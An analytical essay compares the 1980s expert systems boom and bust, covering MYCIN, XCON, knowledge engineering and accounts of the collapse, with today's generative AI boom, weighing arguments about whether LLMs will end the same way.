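# Comparing the 1980s expert systems boom with the generative AI boom

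## What expert systems were and how the 1980s boom ended

An expert system is a computer program that applies rules taken from human specialists to problems in one narrow field, such as choosing an antibiotic or checking an order for computer parts. Expert systems were the best-known commercial form of artificial intelligence (AI) in the 1980s. Companies and governments spent heavily on them, and start-ups formed to sell them. By the early 1990s the industry had collapsed.

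Generative AI, which produces text, code, images or other content, has renewed interest in the expert systems boom. Spending on generative AI since 2022 far exceeds anything from the 1980s, and some historians, researchers and investors expect this boom to end similarly. Whether the comparison holds depends partly on how expert systems worked and why their market failed. People who lived through the failure still disagree about its causes.

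### Rules and the inference engine

The standard example of an expert system is MYCIN, a program that a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* divides the program into a knowledge base and an inference engine. The knowledge base holds facts and rules about the subject, and most of the rules have the form "if A and B, then C". The inference engine is a general procedure for applying whatever rules the knowledge base contains to a given case.

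Separating the knowledge base from the reasoning procedure made programs easier to revise. The MYCIN group recalls in *Knowledge Engineering* that the earliest version of DENDRAL, an older Stanford program for chemists, had the atomic weight of carbon written into its code, and adding a new element meant rewriting that code. With a separate knowledge base, a specialist's correction changes a rule but not the reasoning procedure.

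Four rules about a desk lamp are enough to show the procedure at work:

1. If the lamp is dark and the other sockets in the room are dead, then the circuit has no power.
2. If the circuit has no power and the circuit breaker is off, then reset the breaker.
3. If the circuit has no power and the circuit breaker is on, then call an electrician.
4. If the lamp is dark and the other sockets in the room work, then replace the bulb.

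In backward chaining, the inference engine starts from a goal, here a remedy, and works back to the facts that would establish it. Rule 2 ends in a remedy, so the engine tries it first. Rule 2 requires that the circuit has no power, which is not yet on record, but Rule 1 can establish it, so the engine turns to Rule 1. No rule concludes that the lamp is dark or that the sockets are dead, so the program prints a question for the user about each. The user confirms both, Rule 1 applies, and the program records that the circuit has no power. Rule 2 still requires one more fact, so the program prints a question about the breaker. The user replies that it is off, and the program displays the advice to reset it. If the user had replied that the breaker was on, Rule 2 would have failed and Rule 3 would have produced the advice to call an electrician, with no further questions.

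Forward chaining works in the opposite direction, starting with all the facts. The user enters that the lamp is dark, the sockets are dead and the breaker is off. The engine scans the rules, finds that Rule 1 applies, and adds its conclusion to the record. Rule 2 then applies on the next scan. The engine stops when a scan yields nothing new, having reached the same advice as backward chaining. Forward chaining suits monitoring and classification, where all the observations are available at the start, according to IEEE's *Expert Systems*, while backward chaining suits diagnosis because it ignores rules that have no bearing on the goal. MYCIN mostly used backward chaining.

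Either way, the program can list the rules it used, so the user can check its explanation. Rules can also carry a degree of confidence. One MYCIN rule from 1974 uses five facts about a blood sample and how the infection entered the body to identify the organism as a type called bacteroides, with a certainty of 0.9.

The lamp rules also fail when the lamp is unplugged. An unplugged lamp satisfies Rule 4, so the program recommends a new bulb, and nothing in the output shows that whoever wrote the rules overlooked this case. Adding a fifth rule about the plug isn't enough, because Rule 4 still applies and somebody has to rewrite it too. This takes a minute with four rules, but with several hundred, finding every rule that a change affects becomes a job in itself.

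### Knowledge engineering and shells

Knowledge engineers wrote the rules by interviewing specialists and putting their knowledge into a form a program could use. The MYCIN group describes this process in *Knowledge Engineering* as a loop. The specialist proposes a new rule or a change, and the engineer enters it and reruns old cases to check that the program still handles them correctly. If it doesn't, the two discuss the rule again. Otherwise, the specialist tries new cases until the program gets one wrong, and the loop starts over. The process ends when the program has handled a substantial number of new cases without trouble.

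The loop was slow, and better software only partly removed the causes. The engineer knew far less about the subject than the specialist did, and the words a specialist uses to explain a subject to a novice were probably too loose for a program that had to perform at a high level. The MYCIN group had also assumed that a specialist could add a rule without looking at the others and without learning how the inference engine would use it. Both assumptions proved wrong in practice. The slowness and cost of turning specialists' knowledge into rules by hand became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

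A shell is an expert system sold without rules, which the customer adds. The idea came from the same laboratory, where the Stanford researchers removed the medical rules from MYCIN and called the remainder EMYCIN. A company called Teknowledge turned EMYCIN into a product, and IntelliCorp, Inference Corporation and Carnegie Group also sold tools and services. Most products could handle tens of rules and good ones could handle hundreds, while only a few expert systems had thousands, according to Software Memories' *AI memories*, a blog post by an analyst who worked with these vendors. Teknowledge's standard demonstration chose a wine to go with a meal and had about 40 rules. When the analyst asked for something more serious, the company said it lacked the resources. He later took that as a sign of how hard the technology was to use.

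### From the first commercial systems to the slump

The commercial history begins around 1980, when the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) started using XCON, an expert system that configured customers' orders. In 1981 Japan's government presented its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for new computers and AI software, at a conference in Tokyo. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who had done most to promote expert systems, praised the plan there. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) recounts that he then went home and toured American computer science departments to warn of the threat it posed. The United States, Britain and the European Community soon had large programmes of their own.

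Private money arrived at the same time. Peter Hart, who co-founded an expert systems company in 1983, remembered that a new one seemed to form every week, according to the historian Thomas Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. In 1984 the annual meeting of American AI researchers was starting to feel like a trade show. On a panel there, Drew McDermott of Yale University described a worst case in which every start-up failed, large companies lost interest and researchers renamed their projects to avoid the word AI. He said some people already called this the "AI winter". The term now means a period of years in which money, people and attention leave AI research as a whole.

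The boom peaked in the middle of the decade. A 1985 report by the market research firm INPUT has the heading "AI Market Exploding". Several hundred expert systems were in industrial use, according to exhibition text from 1985–86 in the Computer History Museum's archive. One diagnosed faults in the cookers that Campbell Soup used to sterilise its cans. A National Academies report reproduces a 1984 survey of 86 users of knowledge engineering tools. The survey's list of benefits customers hoped for starts with replicating and preserving expertise, ahead of productivity and cost savings.

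The boom began to end around 1987. The market for Lisp machines, which were workstations specialised for AI programs, collapsed that year, according to an archived Wikipedia entry, *AI winter*. At the end of 1987 DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave up its flagship project to build a self-driving land vehicle. Teknowledge, an expert systems vendor, cut 60 of its 200 staff, Tech Monitor reported. The insurer Equitable Life disbanded its whole research and development group, including AI, and many AI programmers in finance were sending out résumés, according to a summary of the *Spang Robinson Report, V4 N2* (1988), a trade newsletter. The retreat was uneven, though, as the same issue reported that the US National Library of Medicine was actively recruiting AI programmers.

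How long the winter lasted depends on the measure. The Wikipedia entry dates its end to 1993. Haigh calls it a two-decade slump, partly because mentions of artificial intelligence in English-language books were still falling in 2010. He adds that the decline may not reflect what happened outside the United States and Britain. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

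The fate of the systems already in use is less clear than the fate of the industry. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 systems in use, and 97 percent of the papers dated from 1986 or later. Durkin (1996), in *Expert systems*, called reports of expert systems' decline greatly exaggerated. Neither source settles the question. Companies publish papers about projects they are proud of and seldom announce that they have switched one off, so the number of publications can rise while use falls. Still, the papers make it unlikely that all use ended suddenly in 1987. Vendor failure, meaning the closure or distressed sale of most companies that sell a technology, can happen without user abandonment, meaning that organisations stop using the technology.

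### Three accounts of why the boom ended

Three writers have offered explanations that differ enough to be worth testing against the present boom:

- The AI researcher Ted Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts most of the weight on the technology. Expert systems suffered from brittleness, a tendency to fail badly on cases at or beyond the edge of what they were built for, as with the unplugged lamp. They could not learn, so each change in the world called for more rules written by hand, and the upkeep was expensive. They also tended to cover a small part of a professional's work. A program that diagnoses illness does little for doctors, in his example, because diagnosis is a small part of their job.
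- Haigh puts it on the customers, most of whom struggled to build the in-house skills that the software demanded. Companies bought a product meant to replace scarce experts and found that they had to hire a different kind of scarce expert to look after it. DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems by 1989. Few other companies could afford that, especially once a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages.
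- The computer scientist James Hendler (2008), in *Avoiding Another AI Winter*, looks to the conditions around AI research. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, summarises his three causes. The US government had cut AI funding in the 1970s, and the effect took five to ten years to arrive because approved projects ran their course. AI researchers then "disowned" expert systems in favour of topics where they had made less progress. Meanwhile the hardware needed to run AI programs became much cheaper and easier to own, which upset the existing balance of power within research.

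The accounts disagree partly because they explain different events. Haigh explains why a software market collapsed. Hendler explains an AI winter and regards expert systems as a success in industry. Senator covers both events and says that people came to see expert systems as a failed technology.

Senator's own figures give some support to Hendler's view that researchers walked away from something that worked. Senator counted words in the titles of conference papers. After 1989, when a separate conference for applications in actual use began, expert systems disappeared from the titles at the main research conference. At the applications conference, the word "expert" appeared in six of 30 titles in 1989 and still in four of 18 in 1996. Titles are a crude measure, but this is the pattern one would expect if researchers lost interest before users did. Harmon (2017), in *Where In the World Are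 Rules-Based Expert Systems?*, writes that most researchers had moved on from rules by the end of the 1980s because other approaches offered better chances for learning and more flexible ways of storing knowledge. If he is right, researchers disowned expert systems largely because of the weakness that Senator describes, and Hendler's and Senator's accounts partly overlap.

Hendler's point about funding is harder to accept. The Wikipedia entry dates DARPA's general cuts to university AI research to 1973–74. A delay of five to ten years would put their effect between 1978 and 1984, when the boom was growing, and large amounts of new public money were arriving by 1983. Haigh says the supposed AI winter of the 1970s never happened and describes the decade as one of steady growth for AI research. The cuts might have done slower damage, for instance by reducing the number of people trained in the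 field, but that is a different argument from Hendler's.

Senator and Haigh both point to the burden of maintaining expert systems, but they differ over whether it could have been fixed. If rules were inherently expensive to maintain, more trained staff would only have spread the expense. The market should have recovered as universities trained more people if a shortage of staff was the constraint, as Haigh argues. His main evidence is a comparison with relational databases, which universities and companies brought to market at about the same time and which thrived. The comparison shows that difficult software from academic founders could sell, but not that skills made the difference, since databases replaced systems that every large company already had and expert systems mostly did not. Haigh's own history of teaching also provides some evidence against his explanation. By 1991 the leading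 American curriculum prescribed nine hours of AI lectures for every computer science student, yet the market did not revive. This evidence is weak, however, because nine hours is too little to train a knowledge engineer.

The industry's founders also disagree about why the boom ended. In the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), the transcript of a meeting of expert systems pioneers, Feigenbaum recalled the head of Fujitsu's laboratories telling him in 1987 that the knowledge was too hard to get. Doug Lenat, who had advised Inference Corporation, blamed tools so complicated that customers began by turning off most of the features. Paul Harmon, who had covered the industry in a newsletter, thought there had never been enough demand. Brad Allen of Inference said that early government money had given the companies a badly skewed picture of their market. Inference took in a million dollars a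 month soon after its first product shipped, almost all of it from early adopters who then found the software too expensive or decided to build their own.

The speakers were recalling events from thirty years earlier, and some had reasons to prefer one explanation to another. Several of them still said, as Senator does, that the costly part of an expert system was the knowledge, which a shell did not include. "We were selling reasoning, not answers," Feigenbaum said.

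### What a large language model is

Most generative AI today relies on large language models (LLMs) and related models. An LLM is a neural network, which consists of numbers called weights and a fixed procedure for calculating an output from an input. Developers train it on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, a piece of text that is often part of a word, and then train it further to be useful.

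Training starts with random weights. Software runs a passage through the network, compares the predicted next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real one more probable. After trillions of tokens, the weights encode a great deal about language and the subjects people write about. Further training, using example answers and ratings of the model's own answers, teaches the model to follow instructions. A typical model will suggest checking a lamp's plug even though nobody wrote a rule about lamps. The drawback, as Senator notes, is that people can hardly examine knowledge in this form, and some of it is wrong.

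A person gives the model a prompt, which is the text of a question or instruction and any documents it needs. The model generates one token, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. The weights normally stay fixed throughout.

An agent is an LLM connected to tools such as a search engine or a programming environment. The model writes a command, other software carries it out and adds the result to the prompt, and this repeats until the task is finished or a limit is reached.

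## The argument that the language model boom will end the same way

People who expect the LLM boom to end as the expert systems boom did rarely set out their reasoning step by step. Pieced together from what they have written and said, the argument has four premises:

1. The 1980s boom had certain features: inflated claims, corporate pilots (limited trials before a decision on wider use), specialised hardware, scarce talent and thin returns.
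2. Those features led to the collapse.
3. The LLM boom has the same features.
4. No difference between the two booms blocks the same result.

The argument is that the 1980s boom had certain features, that those features caused its collapse, and that the LLM boom is similar in the relevant ways and so will collapse too. Historical records can mostly establish the first premise. The second is harder to establish because people who took part in the boom still disagree about why it collapsed. The third is the easiest to challenge, since one relevant difference is enough to defeat the analogy, however many features the two booms share.

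Specialised hardware is one feature that accompanied the collapse but explains little of it. Senator writes that Lisp machines lost their market when general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun and Apollo, which had far more customers, overtook them. Shells also became available on PCs and ordinary workstations, so the decline of Lisp machines does not explain why the software stopped selling. Senator puts more weight on brittleness and the inability to learn, neither of which is among the five features. If he is right about the 1980s, a boom could have all five features and survive, provided the technology worked well enough.

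Calling the claims made for LLMs inflated and the returns thin assumes part of the argument's conclusion. Claims are inflated if the technology falls short of them, and returns are thin if they don't justify the spending in the time investors allow. Historians can judge both for the 1980s because they know how the decade ended, but the outcome for LLMs is not yet known. A more careful premise would be only that spending and promises are running ahead of earnings so far. That is easier to check, but it is also true of the early years of many technologies that succeeded.

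The shortage of specialists in the 1980s is only partly comparable to today's situation. Back then the customers themselves needed the specialists, and Haigh thinks this ruined the market. His *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a February 2025 column in Communications of the ACM, describes a different arrangement for machine learning in the 2010s. Developers packaged the techniques into services and code libraries, which programmers could use with only a vague idea of the algorithms inside. Most companies that use LLMs also get them as a service. A shortage of AI researchers today mainly affects the companies that build the models, so it need not do the damage that Haigh describes.

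### Four things a collapse can mean

"End the same way" can mean that vendors fail, that users abandon the technology, that an AI winter follows, or that there is a valuation bust, which is a large and lasting fall in the prices investors put on AI companies. Customers who only switch suppliers don't count as abandoning the technology.

McDermott's worst case from 1984, which Haigh quotes, combined all of these except a valuation bust. They can also happen separately. Cisco, the networking equipment maker, briefly became the world's most valuable company in March 2000. Haigh notes that by early 2025 it was no longer in the top 50, although its sales and profits had grown. People who bought shares at the peak did badly, but the company and its customers carried on.

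The evidence that valuations of expert systems companies collapsed is indirect. Haigh writes in *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, that nobody wanted to fund AI start-ups once sales slumped, but this doesn't show how far the value of existing companies fell. Investment was also far smaller, usually estimated at around $1 billion for 1985 according to Senator, compared with more than $252 billion of corporate AI investment in 2024. Haigh calls the 1980s bubble government-funded and describes today's AI as funded by investors, so a fall in valuations would probably matter more now.

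Vendors failed more slowly than the usual story suggests. None of the four best-known sellers of shells exists today, but all four outlived the slump of 1987 by more than a decade, though with lower sales and fewer staff. According to Senator, the British firm Logica bought Carnegie Group in 1998, and Inference Corporation was sold in 1999. Teknowledge spun off its government services business and stopped operating some time between 2007 and 2010. IntelliCorp converted its main product to run on PCs and sold its assets only in 2019. These four may be unrepresentative, since small start-ups that closed quickly left less of a record.

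User abandonment is the hardest of the four to establish, partly because the names changed. According to Haigh, programs that automated a complex process by applying rules were called "expert systems" in the 1980s and "business logic" in the 1990s, and rules were also central to the new field of network security. Senator writes that Oracle and other database companies built rule processing into their products. Inside large companies, development groups could no longer expect the AI label to win them resources, and some continued under other names. Counting only projects labeled AI would therefore exaggerate the decline. But the technique's survival doesn't show that the original systems stayed in use. A bank might, for example, have switched off its expert system in 1990 and bought a database with built-in rules in 1995.

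An AI winter did follow, but it reached the market before it reached research. *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits* (Stone, 1987) reports that about 5,100 people and 110 exhibitors came to the 1986 annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society. In 1988, a year after the Lisp machine market collapsed, AAAI recorded 5,588 paid attendees and 96 vendors. The attendance figures may not be strictly comparable, since Stone's is rounded and may include people who didn't pay, but they rule out a steep fall by 1988. The drop in exhibitors is what one would expect if the vendors were in trouble before their audience lost interest.

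Attendance is also an imperfect measure of research. In AAAI's breakdown of the 1988 audience by occupation, research scientists made up 14 percent and deans, professors and teachers another 8 percent, while managers made up 13 percent. Some attendees left the question blank, but many in the audience clearly came from business. In *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI*, Buchanan (2005) recalls that the expert systems boom raised attendance for enough years to bring the society substantial income. In 1987 the society's net income was almost $1.2 million, and its two largest sources were tutorials and exhibits. Attendance could therefore fall because companies stopped sending staff, even if as many researchers came as before.

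Paper submissions to the conference are a more direct measure of an AI winter. ConfIDent, a database of academic conferences, gives 817 submissions in its entry *AAAI 1986* (2023), and 892, 636 and 524 in its entries *AAAI 1990*, *AAAI 1992* and *AAAI 1993*. Submissions were higher in 1990 than at the height of the boom, then fell by 41 percent in three years. The 1993 meeting had to compete with an international AI conference held in odd years, so 1992 is a fairer comparison with 1990. Submissions fell by 29 percent between those two years. Some of the missing papers probably went to newer, more specialised conferences.

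Haigh's figures, which cover a longer period, show that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from a peak in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. Research grants became harder to get, which reduced the opportunities for graduate students and postdocs. But Haigh has seen no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors moved in large numbers to other areas of computer science.

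### Who expects which ending

Senator, an independent consultant, makes the most detailed comparison of the two booms. For his paper at AAAI's January 2026 conference in Singapore, he counted earlier AAAI papers with "Large Language Model" or "LLM" in their titles. He found one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. The word "expert" appeared in eight titles at the first AAAI conference in 1980 and in nine in 1982.

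The early conferences were much smaller, so the raw numbers exaggerate the difference. The counts are also weak evidence of a coming collapse, because attention would rise steeply for a lasting advance as well as for a fad. More interestingly, Senator's older figures show the expert systems category falling from 19 applications in 1983 to six in 1984, at least a year before the commercial boom ended. If a loss of interest among researchers was an early sign of trouble in the 1980s, no such sign had appeared for LLMs by 2025. But the conference changed its categories from year to year, so this pattern is a poor basis for a forecast.

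Senator's other parallels include the need for specialised hardware and a report that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots are failing. He concedes that manufacturers in the 1980s built such hardware in small quantities, mainly for research labs, whereas some of the world's richest companies make today's AI chips, which are part of ordinary computing infrastructure.

Senator proposes three ways a boom can end. The first is disillusionment, in which the technology fails to meet inflated expectations. Research funding dries up, industry stops investing, companies shut down pilots, and researchers invent new names for AI in their proposals. Senator thinks expert systems took this path. The second is realism, in which the bubble deflates slowly while people learn where the technology works and use it as one component of larger systems. The third is explosion, in which the technology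 meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as he thinks the internet did. He considers it "not inconceivable" that LLMs will do the same.

These endings overlap despite their separate names. Senator says the internet had growing pains after the hype of the late 1990s, and those included a severe valuation bust. The internet could still transform the world because its users stayed. The "disillusionment" ending combines user abandonment with an AI winter, but the history of expert systems suggests that an AI winter can happen without many users leaving. Someone who predicts "disillusionment" for LLMs is therefore making several predictions, and some may fail while others come true.

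Senator hopes for, and considers far more likely, a future in which the bubble deflates slowly and LLMs become one more tool for developers, rather than a repeat of the 1980s. He offers little evidence for this view. His comparison gives reasons to worry about disillusionment, and a soft landing depends on researchers and companies learning to be more careful than they were in the 1980s. He also describes a route to an AI winter that has no parallel in the history of expert systems. Competing companies could deploy LLMs without understanding the risks and cause a disaster with major loss of life or money. Governments might then impose broad restrictions, and funding could dry up even if the products sold well.

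Haigh expects a narrower kind of collapse, a valuation bust. He thinks investors will "surely be disappointed" even if generative AI lives up to its promise. In the 19th century, he writes, railways transformed the United States, but overexcited European investors paid for far too many of them. The banker J.P. Morgan made his fortune in the 1880s by buying struggling railway companies cheaply and merging them. Internet investors in the 1990s were right about the technology but still paid too much. Because Haigh bases his forecast on railways and the internet, it doesn't depend on the history of expert systems.

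In his column, Haigh compares 20th-century AI with 21st-century AI in a 12-row table and finds more differences than similarities. Four rows are nearly the same for both eras, which attracted great hype, needed the fastest computers, applied the AI label to an arbitrary collection of technologies and had only a loose connection to human thought. The other eight rows show differences, such as that older AI was mostly academic and rarely left the laboratory, while today's is mostly commercial and large technology companies use it widely. But the table covers all of 20th-century AI, and expert systems were the main exception to the rule that AI stayed in the lab, so on that row the 1980s boom looks more like the present than the table implies.

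Haigh is also doubtful about the technology. He wrote that few if any companies had shown major cost savings from generative AI. He also gave ChatGPT six altered versions of the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle in which a game show contestant can switch from one door to another. Switching didn't help in any of his versions, but ChatGPT recommended it every time. Expert systems were brittle in a similar way, failing on cases that looked familiar but weren't. OpenAI has replaced the model several times since then, so the test is a weak basis for a forecast, though Haigh's point about investors does not depend on it.

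Jerry Kaplan, who co-founded Teknowledge, comes closest to making the full argument. *Is Today's AI Boom Different?* (2025), the Computer History Museum's summary of an October 2025 event, reports that when he was asked whether this boom differs from earlier ones, he replied, "It's different just like last time." He expects the bubble to burst, with dire consequences for all of society. He thinks Teknowledge's business model rested on incorrect assumptions, as the AI industry's does today, and that expert systems collapsed because the technology couldn't do what was promised.

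Kaplan has seen such a failure from the inside, which gives his view some weight, but his two explanations lead to different forecasts. If expert systems failed because they did not work well enough, the outcome for LLMs depends on whether they work well enough, and hype or scarce talent hardly matters. If the business model was the problem, companies could fail while their products remained useful. Kaplan's other remarks fit the second possibility better. He expects AI to change work as earlier labour-saving technologies did, eliminating some jobs and creating new kinds, which would be unlikely if everyone had stopped using it.

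*The AI History That Explains Fears of a Bubble* (2025) connects the same history to investors' present worries, including that OpenAI had yet to make a profit. It attributes AI's earlier disappointments to technologies that failed to evolve into useful applications. This is too simple an explanation for expert systems. DEC and other companies had found applications for them, but too few customers thought an expert system was worth the cost of building and maintaining it.

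### Which premises the counterarguments attack

The main replies to the argument attack different premises, and each depends on something its defenders still have to show.

| Counterargument | Premise it attacks | What its defenders have to show |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs learn from text, so nobody has to write their knowledge as rules | No difference blocks the same result | The cost of writing and maintaining rules was a main cause of the 1980s collapse |
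| One LLM can do many kinds of work, while an expert system covered one narrow field | No difference blocks the same result | Narrowness kept the returns on expert systems low |
| Pilots lead to wider use, and AI companies have real revenue | The LLM boom has the same features | The revenue comes from lasting use and can cover the costs |
| Computing costs are falling, and rich companies make the hardware | The LLM boom has the same features, and no difference blocks the same result | Cheaper computing helps AI companies more than it helps their competitors |
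| People have warned of a new AI winter before, on similar grounds, and it did not come | The features led to the collapse | The earlier periods really did share the features |
| Organisations went on using rules after the boom | The features led to the collapse | Use of the technology matters more than the fate of the companies selling it |

Arguments about learning and breadth are appealing because they concern what the technology can do. Adam Cheyer, who co-founded the company behind the voice assistant Siri, made a similar argument at the same event as Kaplan. He said AI was already solving problems, including mathematical ones that had been open for 50 years, and called it the most powerful tool humanity has created. The New Yorker's *Is A.I. Actually a Bubble?* (2025) likewise says the familiar story of boom and bust doesn't fit the possibilities of a new technology.

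The strength of these replies depends on what caused the first collapse. If Senator is right about brittleness and hand-written rules, there is much less reason to expect a repeat with a technology that learns. If Haigh is right that customers lacked the skills, learning helps only to the extent that it lets a company manage with fewer specialists. And if early buyers led vendors to overestimate demand, as Brad Allen of Inference recalled, sellers of a better technology could still find too few customers at the prices they need.

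Evidence about revenue is more relevant to whether vendors will fail, since a company whose income covers its costs can survive a loss of enthusiasm. It is weaker evidence against a forecast like Haigh's. Cisco had a useful product and paying customers in March 2000, but investors still overpaid for its shares.

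## Knowledge written by hand and knowledge learned from data

If the labour of writing rules contributed to the collapse of expert systems, generative AI avoids one cause of that collapse because it learns from text. Senator writes that people in AI came to see the knowledge acquisition bottleneck as the main obstacle to building expert systems. The best evidence of how much labour was involved comes from XCON, the program that configured customers' orders at DEC, because the people who built and maintained it published figures for almost ten years. But XCON was the success that other companies hoped to copy, so its figures are a better guide to how much work a large computer maker could sustain than to how much a typical customer faced.

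### How XCON grew

DEC let customers choose from hundreds of parts, and most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Some orders lacked an essential part, and others combined incompatible parts. Staff called technical editors found these faults by hand and wrote assembly instructions, and this work held up production. Polit recalls in *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside DEC, that many attempts to automate the work had failed.

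In *The Formative Years* (1981), John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University describes how he wrote the successful program, XCON, which was first called R1. (He is a different person from Drew McDermott, who warned of an AI winter in 1984.) XCON read an order, added or replaced parts until the order was complete and consistent, and printed diagrams showing where each of about 90 components should go. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each step.

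McDermott learned the basics from one DEC engineer and two manuals, and after about three months of work he had a prototype with 250 rules that could handle simple orders. He guessed that it held half the knowledge it needed. Specialists then pointed out its mistakes on harder orders and explained what it should have done. Five months later it had about 750 rules, so the special cases had taken twice as many rules as the basic task. Haigh gives 480 for the first release, probably because he counts only the rules about configuration itself.

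In late 1979 six specialists checked XCON's output on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, but 50 orders were too small a sample of what customers could ask for. After DEC's factories began using XCON, their staff reported problems with about 40 percent of orders between May and December 1980. The problems fell fairly evenly into five classes, including data entry errors and unfounded complaints. Only two classes, wrong rules and missing rules, were faults in the rule base, so such faults affected roughly 16 percent of orders.

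Much of XCON's later growth came from new demands. Between June and December 1980 it grew from about 500 rules to 850, but only about 100 of the new rules supplied missing knowledge identified in problem reports. The rest gave the program new abilities, such as planning how the equipment would fit into a customer's room.

The earlier drop from 750 rules to 500 came from a rewrite that took four person-months. Adding knowledge one piece at a time had left XCON with redundant rules and awkward ways of doing easy things, and McDermott correctly expected it to need another rewrite. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON was performing well but becoming harder to change, and that DEC was writing a successor in a new language designed to make maintenance easier. About half of the rules were changing every year.

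The last known count comes from *Configuring the Computer System*, a set of course notes from the University of Auckland. The notes cite *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (Barker and O'Connor, 1989), a paper by members of DEC's team.

| Date | Rules in XCON | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | about 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after the rewrite | about 500 | McDermott |
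| December 1980 | about 850 | McDermott |
| 1984 | 2,500 | Polit |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |
| September 1988 | 10,129 | University of Auckland |

### The editing load

*A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) cites a DEC estimate that 40 to 50 percent of XCON's product knowledge changed each year. If the same share of its 10,129 rules changed, the 59 technical staff of 1989 would have had roughly 4,050 to 5,060 rules to change a year, or 69 to 86 each. That is about one rule per person every three working days.

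The actual workload was higher. The 59 people maintained all of DEC's internal expert systems, so they also edited other rules, and some of them maintained infrastructure and may have edited no rules at all. A rule that changed three times in a year also counts only once in this estimate. Even so, one rule every three days sounds manageable, but the contents of a rule help explain the effort.

The Auckland notes translate one of these rules into rough English. It decides whether a certain type of disk drive can go into a certain type of cabinet, and it has 14 conditions and five actions. One condition excludes five models of DEC computer by name, another excludes one version of the cabinet, and a third prevents the rule from applying until the program has placed all the drives of a different kind. Whenever DEC launched a computer, somebody had to work out whether it belonged on the list of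 exclusions in this rule and in every other rule with a similar list, which was more work than typing the change.

It was also hard to find people to maintain the rules. DEC's first support group had 12 members. Five of them maintained the rules, and each took about three months to become proficient in the programming language. By 1984 the company was putting trainees through a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

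Yet XCON seems to have paid for itself. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. At $150,000 a year each, a generous allowance for 1989, the 59 staff would have cost less than $9 million. DEC also sold computers for AI work, so it had a reason to publicise a success. But the upkeep would have exceeded the savings only if DEC's figure was several times too high.

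So the bottleneck made expert systems unprofitable only where the savings were too small, because a company needed trained people before it could maintain even a modest rule base. DEC could spread that cost over the tens of thousands of expensive machines it assembled. A firm that hoped to save half a million dollars a year could hardly put two engineers through a year of training. This fits both Haigh's and Senator's accounts of the collapse, and XCON's figures are not enough to choose between them.

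At AT&T, Wright and colleagues built a program called PROSE to configure telephone equipment, some of which changed almost as fast as DEC's products. They replaced most of the if-then rules with structured descriptions of each product, and the software flagged many contradictions automatically. Product specialists could follow the descriptions with a little help. Better design therefore made the knowledge easier to maintain, but it did not slow the changes to the products. The engineers describe the timing of those changes, which they could not control, as their real problem.

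### What specialists know and cannot say

XCON's developers had to get knowledge out of specialists and keep up with a changing world. Learning from text can help most with the first task.

In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that we know more than we can tell. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but could not describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge. If much of what specialists know is tacit, longer interviews will not capture it.

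XCON supports a weaker version of the idea. DEC's specialists could put their knowledge into words, but they had trouble recalling it on request. For two parts of the task, they swore that they had told McDermott everything relevant, and they were wrong. But when they saw the program make a mistake, they could usually say what it should have done, and they often added several related things that nobody had asked about.

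Other knowledge went unmentioned because nobody thought of it as knowledge. In July 1980 a factory manager complained that XCON was adding missing parts to incomplete orders. McDermott was shocked, since he had built the program largely to do that. When an order was incomplete, the factory assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest. About a fifth of orders were incomplete, and XCON's diagrams were useless for assembling them. Once somebody had explained the practice, the fix took less than a month of one person's work.

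Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes the much stronger claim that LLMs' advantage over expert systems lies in tacit knowledge that rules cannot express. The argument is by contradiction. If a set of human-readable rules described everything an LLM does, it would amount to an expert system. But expert systems have proved weaker than LLMs, so no such set can exist, and any rules must leave out whatever makes LLMs better. Cheng's explanation is that skilled judgement depends on many quantities that all affect one another. In Cheng's example, the best wrist angle for Cook Ding, a butcher in an ancient Chinese text, depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on how hard he has pushed.

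The proof generalizes too quickly from the expert systems that people built to all the rule sets that people could ever write. XCON had about 10,000 rules, and its history doesn't show what a system with ten billion could do. An LLM is itself a program that follows explicit arithmetical steps, though a list of them would be far too long for anyone to read. The argument therefore supports only the narrower claim that no rule base small enough for people to write and maintain has matched LLMs across the range of things they do. Cheng considers whether there is simply too much to write down and rejects that explanation because decades of effort failed, but we would also expect decades of failure if the job were merely enormous.

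Cheng's title is also too strong. XCON's knowledge about cabinets and cables was almost entirely explicit, and that knowledge was apparently worth tens of millions of dollars a year. Much of the knowledge that makes LLMs useful is explicit too, such as the syntax of a programming language or the side effects of a drug.

An LLM can learn many patterns that no specialist ever stated, because text contains the results of judgement as well as descriptions of it. Thousands of edited manuscripts show what good editors do, even if none of the editors could explain it. But a model cannot learn a practice from text if the practice left no trace there. A model trained on every manual DEC ever printed would probably have made XCON's mistake with incomplete orders, because none of the manuals recorded how the factory usually handled them.

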